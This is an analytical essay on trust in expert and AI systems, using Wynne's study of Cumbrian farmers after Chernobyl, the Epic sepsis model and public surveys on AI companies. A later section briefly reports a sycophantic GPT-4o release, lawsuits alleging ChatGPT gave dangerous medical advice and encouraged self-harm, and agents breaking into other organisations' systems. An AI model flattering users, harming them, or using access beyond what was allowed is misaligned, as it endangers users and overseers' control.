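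Epic's case shows that more data does not necessarily make up for missing outcomes. The company developed its model on 405,000 patient encounters, more than ten times the number of stays in the Michigan study. But its definition of sepsis reflected the cases clinicians had recognised and billed for, not the ones they had missed. Even the newer study counted a patient as having sepsis only if someone had ordered cultures and given antibiotics, so its sepsis count left out patients whose sepsis nobody suspected.

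The two routes work better together. Once a caseworker reports that short messages get low rankings, the developer knows what to search for and, if its contracts allow, can find out how often this happens elsewhere.

### Someone who understands both sides

Either route needs someone who understands both fields well enough to combine what each side knows, as Collins and Evans argued. At Michigan that person was Singh, who knew what a late sepsis diagnosis means on a ward and could read a model's statistics. Holmes and colleagues want evaluation teams to include people with such "translational" skills.

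A large hospital can employ specialists who know both medicine and data, but a housing charity usually can't afford the equivalent. A national federation of housing charities could hire one analyst to serve all its members and pool their reports. A developer could recruit former caseworkers, who would know whom to ask inside the company but would depend on it for their pay. University researchers are more independent, but they usually want publishable results, and a charity may need an answer within weeks.

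Whoever does this job also has to hear from the people the system affects, because deployers do not always speak for them. Do-Ngoc and Carmel describe a screening tool for workers who may be victims of exploitation. Its developers considered collecting photographs to distinguish workers with similar names. The deployers' frontline staff supported the idea, but the developers decided against it because photographs would expose the workers to too much risk.

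### What it costs, and who can insist on a change

Suppose the housing charity wants to know what share of applicants in real danger the model ranks near the top, to within 10 percentage points either way. With 95 per cent confidence, and assuming the worst case for the calculation, the number of such applicants it needs is

n = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.1² ≈ 96

If 7 per cent of applicants are in real danger, the charity has to follow up about 1,370 people to find 96 who are. At 20 minutes each, that is about 460 hours, or nearly three months' work for one person. Michigan, by contrast, could use outcomes already in its records.

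Getting permission to test a system can take longer than testing it. Legara and colleagues describe a Philippine system that estimates children's body measurements from photographs. Its developers had an early model within two months, after one school visit. Collecting data from more schools took over six months longer, because they had to negotiate approval and access at several sites.

The charity would bear these costs, while most of the benefit would go to the developer and its other customers. Each charity therefore has a reason to wait for another to do the work. A developer could reduce this problem by paying for the testing, but it would need to let the charity publish bad results.

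A more basic objection is that consultation changes nothing unless the people consulted have power. LaRosa argues that disclosing information is not enough if experts still decide what it means, and that communities need authority to contest how developers evaluate and deploy systems. Robodebt supports this view, because a compliance officer's warnings reached senior officials and the government continued the scheme anyway.

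The Epic case is less clear. Michigan had no authority over Epic, but Epic made changes that matched Michigan's criticisms. However, Michigan was a customer with its own researchers and could publish in a leading medical journal. A charity has much less influence, though a contract could give it some, for example by requiring the developer to answer reports by a fixed date and allowing the charity to publish its tests or leave without penalty.

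A right to dictate changes to the model would be harder to justify, because other organisations use the same model and a change that helped one charity's applicants could harm people elsewhere. An applicant also doesn't need that right to get her own ranking corrected. If she can have a caseworker review it, and the caseworker can overrule the model, she may get help even if the developer never changes anything.

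## How the experts lost trust and what restored part of it

A caseworker who reports a fault in an AI system and gets a reply still has to decide whether to believe the reply. By 1987 many Cumbrian farmers had stopped believing government scientists, even when their claims were at least partly true. A few local scientists and officials later won back some trust, but central government apparently never did.

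### From reassurance to disbelief

Officials first said that the fallout posed no risk to health, then that the ban would last about three weeks, and then that caesium levels would still fall soon. Wynne thinks the scientists lost much of the farmers' trust by making these statements without qualification and not admitting a serious mistake when the statements proved wrong. Hill farmers plan around weather, disease and prices they cannot control, so a forecast with no uncertainty sounded odd to them. A farmers' union representative told Wynne's team, "When a scientist says he doesn't know, perhaps there's hope for the future!"

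The scientists were just as confident that isotope measurements cleared Sellafield. When the interviewers asked farmers why they doubted this, many began talking about the 1957 fire. The interviewers did not see this as an answer at first, but then realised that the farmers were judging the new claim by how the authorities had behaved over the fire.

Later events had further damaged trust. Sellafield's operators had misled an official inquiry into childhood leukaemia about the plant's past discharges, though Wynne leaves open whether they meant to. In February 1987 ministry officials refused to let an American television crew film a public meeting with farmers. The producer said his team had found more openness in communist Poland, and farmers often repeated the remark.

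A farmer did not need any chemistry to become this doubtful. Suppose he starts out 90 per cent sure that the scientists are reliable. Reliable scientists' confident statements turn out right nine times in ten, and unreliable ones' only four times in ten. Each failure then divides the odds that the scientists are reliable by six:

odds after two failures = 9 × (0.1 / 0.6)² = 0.25

A 20 per cent chance that the scientists are reliable gives their next confident statement an even chance of being right (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4). However, the early failures probably came from the same mistake about upland soil. A farmer who counted them as a single failure would give the next statement a 70 per cent chance of being right. In either case, he would be sensible to want more than the scientists' word about Sellafield.

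### Wynne's seven criteria

Wynne lists seven questions by which people without scientific training judge scientific advice.

| Question | Cumbrian example |
|---|---|
| Does the knowledge work? | The forecasts failed |
| Do scientists' claims take account of other knowledge? | Scientists monitored sheep without considering where they had grazed |
| Does scientists' practice take account of it? | Scientists fenced in fell sheep for the bentonite trial against the farmers' advice |
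| Is the form of the knowledge familiar, as well as its content? | Officials spoke with certainty and used averages for very different farms |
| Are scientists open to criticism? | They admitted no errors or oversights |
| Whom do the experts work for, and what is their record? | The authorities had been secretive about the 1957 fire |
| What other issues does people's experience connect with this one? | Farmers linked Chernobyl to Sellafield, while scientists saw no connection |

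Only the first question directly tests whether the experts are right. People need the others mainly when they cannot check for themselves. The question about form is the least obvious. One farmer complained that officials thought "a farm is a farm and a ewe is a ewe", and advice in that style sounded ignorant to him even before he considered what it said.

Wynne drew the list from his interviews and did not test which questions matter most or how well they predict whom people believe. The questions can also lead people to misjudge a scientist. An honest scientist who works for a distrusted ministry does badly on the question about employers, and a dishonest one can seem open to criticism by admitting small mistakes.

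Wynne also argues that trust follows from people's relationships and their sense of who they are, and is not a separate attitude that an institution can raise with better messages. The farmers saw themselves as specialists in a difficult craft, and officials who ignored that craft threatened the farmers' standing. But the farmers also had ties to people who worked at Sellafield, so many felt loyalty as well as distrust. They also knew that they depended on the experts, and one said that you don't argue with a doctor who injects you in the backside to cure a headache.

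This mixture helps explain why the farmers seemed to turn hostile so suddenly. They had shown no open hostility after the fire and largely stayed out of a 1977 public inquiry into expanding the plant. Wynne warns that authorities who mistake such silence for acceptance will see later protest as irrational.

The argument is hard to test, because almost any mixture of trust and distrust would fit it. Even if it is right, messages may still matter. The ministry could have said in June 1986 that nobody had measured how long caesium stays available to plants in peat. Admitting this would have done the ministry little harm, and the union representative's remark suggests that some farmers would have respected it.

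### Measuring the sheep together

The relationship improved first on the farms. Under the Mark and Release scheme, farmers helped the monitoring teams and discussed with them what the readings meant. Nisbet calls this process co-expertise, which means that experts and residents measure, interpret and decide together. Nisbet writes that it restored the farmers' dignity and gave them a sense of control.

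The teams also surveyed some farms to decide whether to lift the restrictions for good. In summer, when caesium levels were highest, they measured every sheep within 24 hours of its leaving the upland pasture. Farmers widely accepted these surveys, perhaps because the teams tested the sheep when they were most likely to fail. Officials separately monitored more than 11,000 carcasses at slaughterhouses in 1989 and found none above the limit.

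Some scientists stayed for several days and talked informally about their research. Farmers came to regard the Institute of Terrestrial Ecology, which ran the Merlewood laboratory, as plain-speaking and independent. Its scientists lived in the area. Farmers also trusted union officials, auctioneers and local ministry staff they knew personally.

When the farmers saw how uncertain the measurements were, they lost some of their trust in officials who had spoken as if there were no uncertainty, but scientists who admitted it gained credibility.

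In 1997 scientists from the National Radiological Protection Board began meeting farmers, unions, landowners and conservation bodies to discuss alternatives to testing every sheep. The options included keeping lambs on better land, improving the upland grass, supplying clean feed, monitoring sheep at market, and giving sheep slow-release capsules of Prussian blue, a pigment that reduces how much caesium the gut absorbs. The restrictions stayed in place after farmers or other groups rejected many of these ideas because they would damage protected landscapes, spoil the lamb's natural image, cost too much or work only on a small scale.

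The Food Standards Agency brought many of the same groups together again in August 2010. They considered testing only a sample of each flock, such as 10 per cent, and rejected that too. When they discussed what ending the restrictions would require, they thought consumers' perception of the health risk mattered most. The agency opened a 12-week public consultation in November 2011 and received 15 responses. Most supported its view that the risk was very low, but a few Welsh farmers feared that consumers would misunderstand a discussion of risk and turn against Welsh lamb.

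Nisbet worked on the 1997 dialogue herself, and she reports no measurements of trust before or after any of these efforts. Her account makes it plausible that shared measurement improved relations between farmers and local scientists, but those relations might have improved anyway over time and as most farms left the scheme.

### Why the restrictions lasted, and why they ended

According to Nisbet, the first 20 years of co-expertise "overwhelmingly favoured" keeping Mark and Release. This complicates the view that dialogue freed the farmers. Keeping the scheme made sense because Britain had been through several food scares, including BSE (mad cow disease), and the scheme let farmers tell buyers that every sheep from the restricted areas had been tested.

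But the discussions were mostly about better ways to enforce the limit of 1,000 Bq/kg. Nisbet writes that the authorities had kept the limit "without question" after the immediate emergency. Wynne objects to this kind of framing, in which people can take part fully in a discussion and still have no chance to question the assumption behind it.

Radiation experts reopened the question. In 2007 and 2009 the International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose recommendations many governments follow, advised judging long-term contamination by the dose people receive. For lamb, the calculation is

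yearly dose = caesium per kilogram × kilograms eaten × dose per becquerel

An adult receives a dose of about 0.000013 millisieverts from each becquerel of caesium-137 eaten. To reach the reference level of 1 millisievert in a year, someone would have to eat about 77 kilograms of lamb at the old limit of 1,000 Bq/kg. The agency's highest estimate, 0.21 millisieverts, was equivalent to eating only about 16 kilograms of such lamb, so there was no longer a good reason for the restrictions.

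The farmers' knowledge of sheep could not have produced this result. But farmers, unions and traders had kept asking how long the restrictions would last, and the people at the workshop told the agency how to explain the change to consumers. The change in the measure of risk made it possible to end the restrictions. The agency received no adverse comments from consumers, so the dialogue seems to have helped the government end them smoothly.

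Nisbet says a deep distrust of central government remained throughout. This is plausible, but the only source she cites for it is Wynne's 1989 article, which cannot show what farmers thought in 2012.

### The same questions for AI developers

Wynne's questions also help to explain current disputes over AI companies. In October 2026 eight American states sued OpenAI. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), they allege that the company undermined safety in pursuit of profit while misleading people into thinking that ChatGPT is adequately tested for safety. They say the chatbot has given dangerous medical advice and encouraged people to harm themselves. These allegations concern whether the company's safety claims are true and whose interests its experts serve.

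*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it will keep working with experts on further safeguards. All the alleged incidents may date from before August, when the company introduced a version for teenagers with stronger protections. The watchdog group Common Sense Media says some of those protections do not work as intended. The states still have to prove their claims in court. Their attorneys general also have a political interest in the case, since defending children's safety can win votes.

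OpenAI has been more open to criticism than the ministry was. It published a detailed account of its mistake within days of withdrawing the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. OpenAI and Anthropic have also disclosed that their agents broke into other organisations' systems, but the states now include the break-ins by OpenAI's agents among their complaints. A developer that admits an error may gain credibility with the public, but it may also give evidence to people who sue it, so its lawyers have a reason to advise silence. The evaluators who now work inside the two companies can check some of what an admission leaves out.

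People's experience of social media affects how they judge AI, much as the 1957 fire affected how farmers judged news about Chernobyl. Two months before the states sued OpenAI, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over harm to teenagers on Facebook and Instagram, according to Fortune. A parent who remembers that case may not believe another technology company's assurances about children. This inference is weaker than the farmers' because OpenAI did not run those platforms, whereas the farmers had dealt with the same nuclear authorities for decades.

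### How many people trust AI companies

Anthropic (2026) published a survey of 51,993 Americans that YouGov carried out in November and December 2025. In it, 15 per cent trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. About 20 per cent trusted the federal government, and 43 per cent trusted independent experts. When respondents chose the three measures most likely to make AI benefit humanity, 47 per cent included holding companies legally liable for harm, and 29 per cent included independent watchdogs with real power.

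Anthropic had no obvious reason to make AI companies look bad, so the low figure is fairly credible. But the question was about who should make decisions. Someone could believe a company reports its safety tests honestly and still not want it to decide how the whole country uses AI.

More recent figures are also fairly negative. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that American sentiment about AI was 42 out of 100 in an October survey of more than 7,300 adults. But the United States is not typical. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which draws on surveys from more than 30 countries, describes people in Southeast Asia as the most optimistic about AI and the most trusting of their governments to regulate it.

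The research firm EMARKETER reports that 59 per cent of American adults and 55 per cent of experts had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly. The experts were far more hopeful about the technology, with 69 per cent expecting it to help the economy, against 21 per cent of the public. That they knew more about AI but had hardly any more confidence in the companies suggests that distrust does not come mainly from ignorance.

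Some evidence favours the deficit model. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, found that people more familiar with AI tend to trust it more. Familiarity may increase trust, but people who already trust AI are also more likely to use it. In Anthropic's survey, people who used AI daily both at work and at home trusted every institution listed more than others did, including governments. This suggests they were partly just more trusting people. Yet 74 per cent of them wanted the government involved in AI, compared with 71 per cent of all respondents.

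People can also use AI more while still worrying about it. Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, found that 65 per cent of American adults had used a language model in the past week, up from 52 per cent in early 2025, but 69 per cent thought AI would weaken the bonds between people. A company that treats its number of users as evidence of trust would make the same mistake as an official who took the farmers' silence after 1957 for acceptance.

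### What more information would change

Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, found that 39 per cent of American adults and 91 per cent of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Park (2026), in *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a Korean summary of the study, reports that the samples were 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff, and that the two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do.

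This agreement makes a simple version of the deficit model less plausible. If the public already sees today's AI much as its builders do, teaching people what it can do will not close most of the gap in forecasts. The staff may still know something the public does not, because they work with unreleased models and see how fast those models improve. They may also be too optimistic, since people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to join an AI company, and staff profit if the company succeeds. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations, and it measured expectations, not trust.

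The figures may also overstate how much the two groups agree about the present. According to Park, between 12 and 21 per cent of the public answered "don't know", depending on the question, and the researchers left those answers out. Staff could skip a question but had no "don't know" option. The analysis may therefore have dropped many of the people who knew least, as well as people whose views were complicated. Wynne warned that an efficient attitude survey could easily have recorded his farmers as "don't knows".

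In *Your AI Training Is Built on a Model That Failed* (2026), Sam Illingworth, a professor of critical AI literacy at Edinburgh Napier University, argues that many institutions still rely on the deficit model. In most AI literacy programmes, he says, experts decide what people should know, put it into a course and deliver it. They measure success by attendance and seldom ask staff or students what they already know or what worries them. He wants programmes to record whether participants contributed their own knowledge and whether the institution acted on their concerns.

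His criticism of the courses is reasonable, but he overstates what the Cumbrian case shows when he writes that the farmers' knowledge could have exposed the flawed assumptions about soil. No farmer in Wynne's paper questioned those assumptions. Illingworth (2026), in *Slow AI*, more carefully says the lesson was not that local knowledge is always right.

People also get facts wrong, and then information can help. Farmers who thought that none of the caesium came from Chernobyl were mistaken. Illingworth has built a game in which players try to tell real academic references from AI-invented ones, and he reports that most score at around chance. They need to check that a reference exists, which a short course could teach them to do. A caseworker who wrongly believes that a model learns from her corrections also needs someone to tell her that it doesn't.

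But people also have to believe whoever supplies the information. The ministry's isotope measurements were good evidence that some of the caesium came from Chernobyl, but many farmers did not believe the people who presented them. More farmers might have accepted the same measurements if the Merlewood scientists had explained them and said what the isotope ratio could not show.

### Deserving trust and winning acceptance

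People's trust in an institution can differ from how much trust it deserves. Many farmers at first trusted the ministry's three-week forecast, which did not deserve it. The ministry's later assurance that contaminated lamb was not reaching the shops was much better founded, as the slaughterhouse tests showed.

Designers can raise trust without making a system more reliable. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) varied how an AI search engine presented its answers while keeping the model and its output the same. Even references and links that were not rigorous increased people's trust. A developer that judged its success only by trust would have little reason to correct those references.

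Participation can have the same fault. *Trust by Context, Not by Design?* (2026), a Swiss study of AI for civic use, cites a review of more than 3,000 articles on public involvement. According to the review, most articles treated participation as a result of government automation, as something the technology shapes, or as a technocratic way to build trust. None of these approaches gives the people involved much influence over whether or how to use a system.

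The results can also mislead the people who commissioned them. The sociologist Oman, in *Improving AI is reliant on evidence that includes people’s experiences and opinions*, describes a review of 320 pieces of evidence on public views of AI. She and her colleague Sara Cannizzaro found that researchers who were positive about AI tended to report that the public was too, while critics tended to report that the public was worried. In one case, researchers concluded that Black women supported the use of AI in breast cancer diagnosis. They had approached only Black women and worded the questions in a way that made this conclusion easy to reach. Oman calls this "inclusion washing". A hospital that relied on such a finding could unknowingly buy a system its patients do not want.

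The 1977 inquiry into expanding the Sellafield site, then called Windscale, is an older example. Wynne both took part in it as an activist and studied it. In *Strife of Brian*, an interview with Antonsen and Nilsen (2013), he says the inquiry became a ritual that gave authority to a political commitment, partly by making the public passively accept it. Nine years later, many of the farmers who had stayed out of the argument told his team they had doubted the authorities for years. The inquiry had evidently not resolved their distrust, though it may not have caused it.

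This kind of consultation is likely to backfire because the organisers have a reason to treat serious objections as a sign that it has failed. Participants who see that nothing has changed have new evidence that the institution is closed to criticism, and will probably be harder to persuade next time.

Researchers could test whether real influence works better by randomly assigning some housing charities to let applicants change how a model is used, and others only to ask for their views. They would need to measure more than trust, because applicants with real influence might discover that the model was unreliable. Their trust should then fall, even though the exercise had succeeded.
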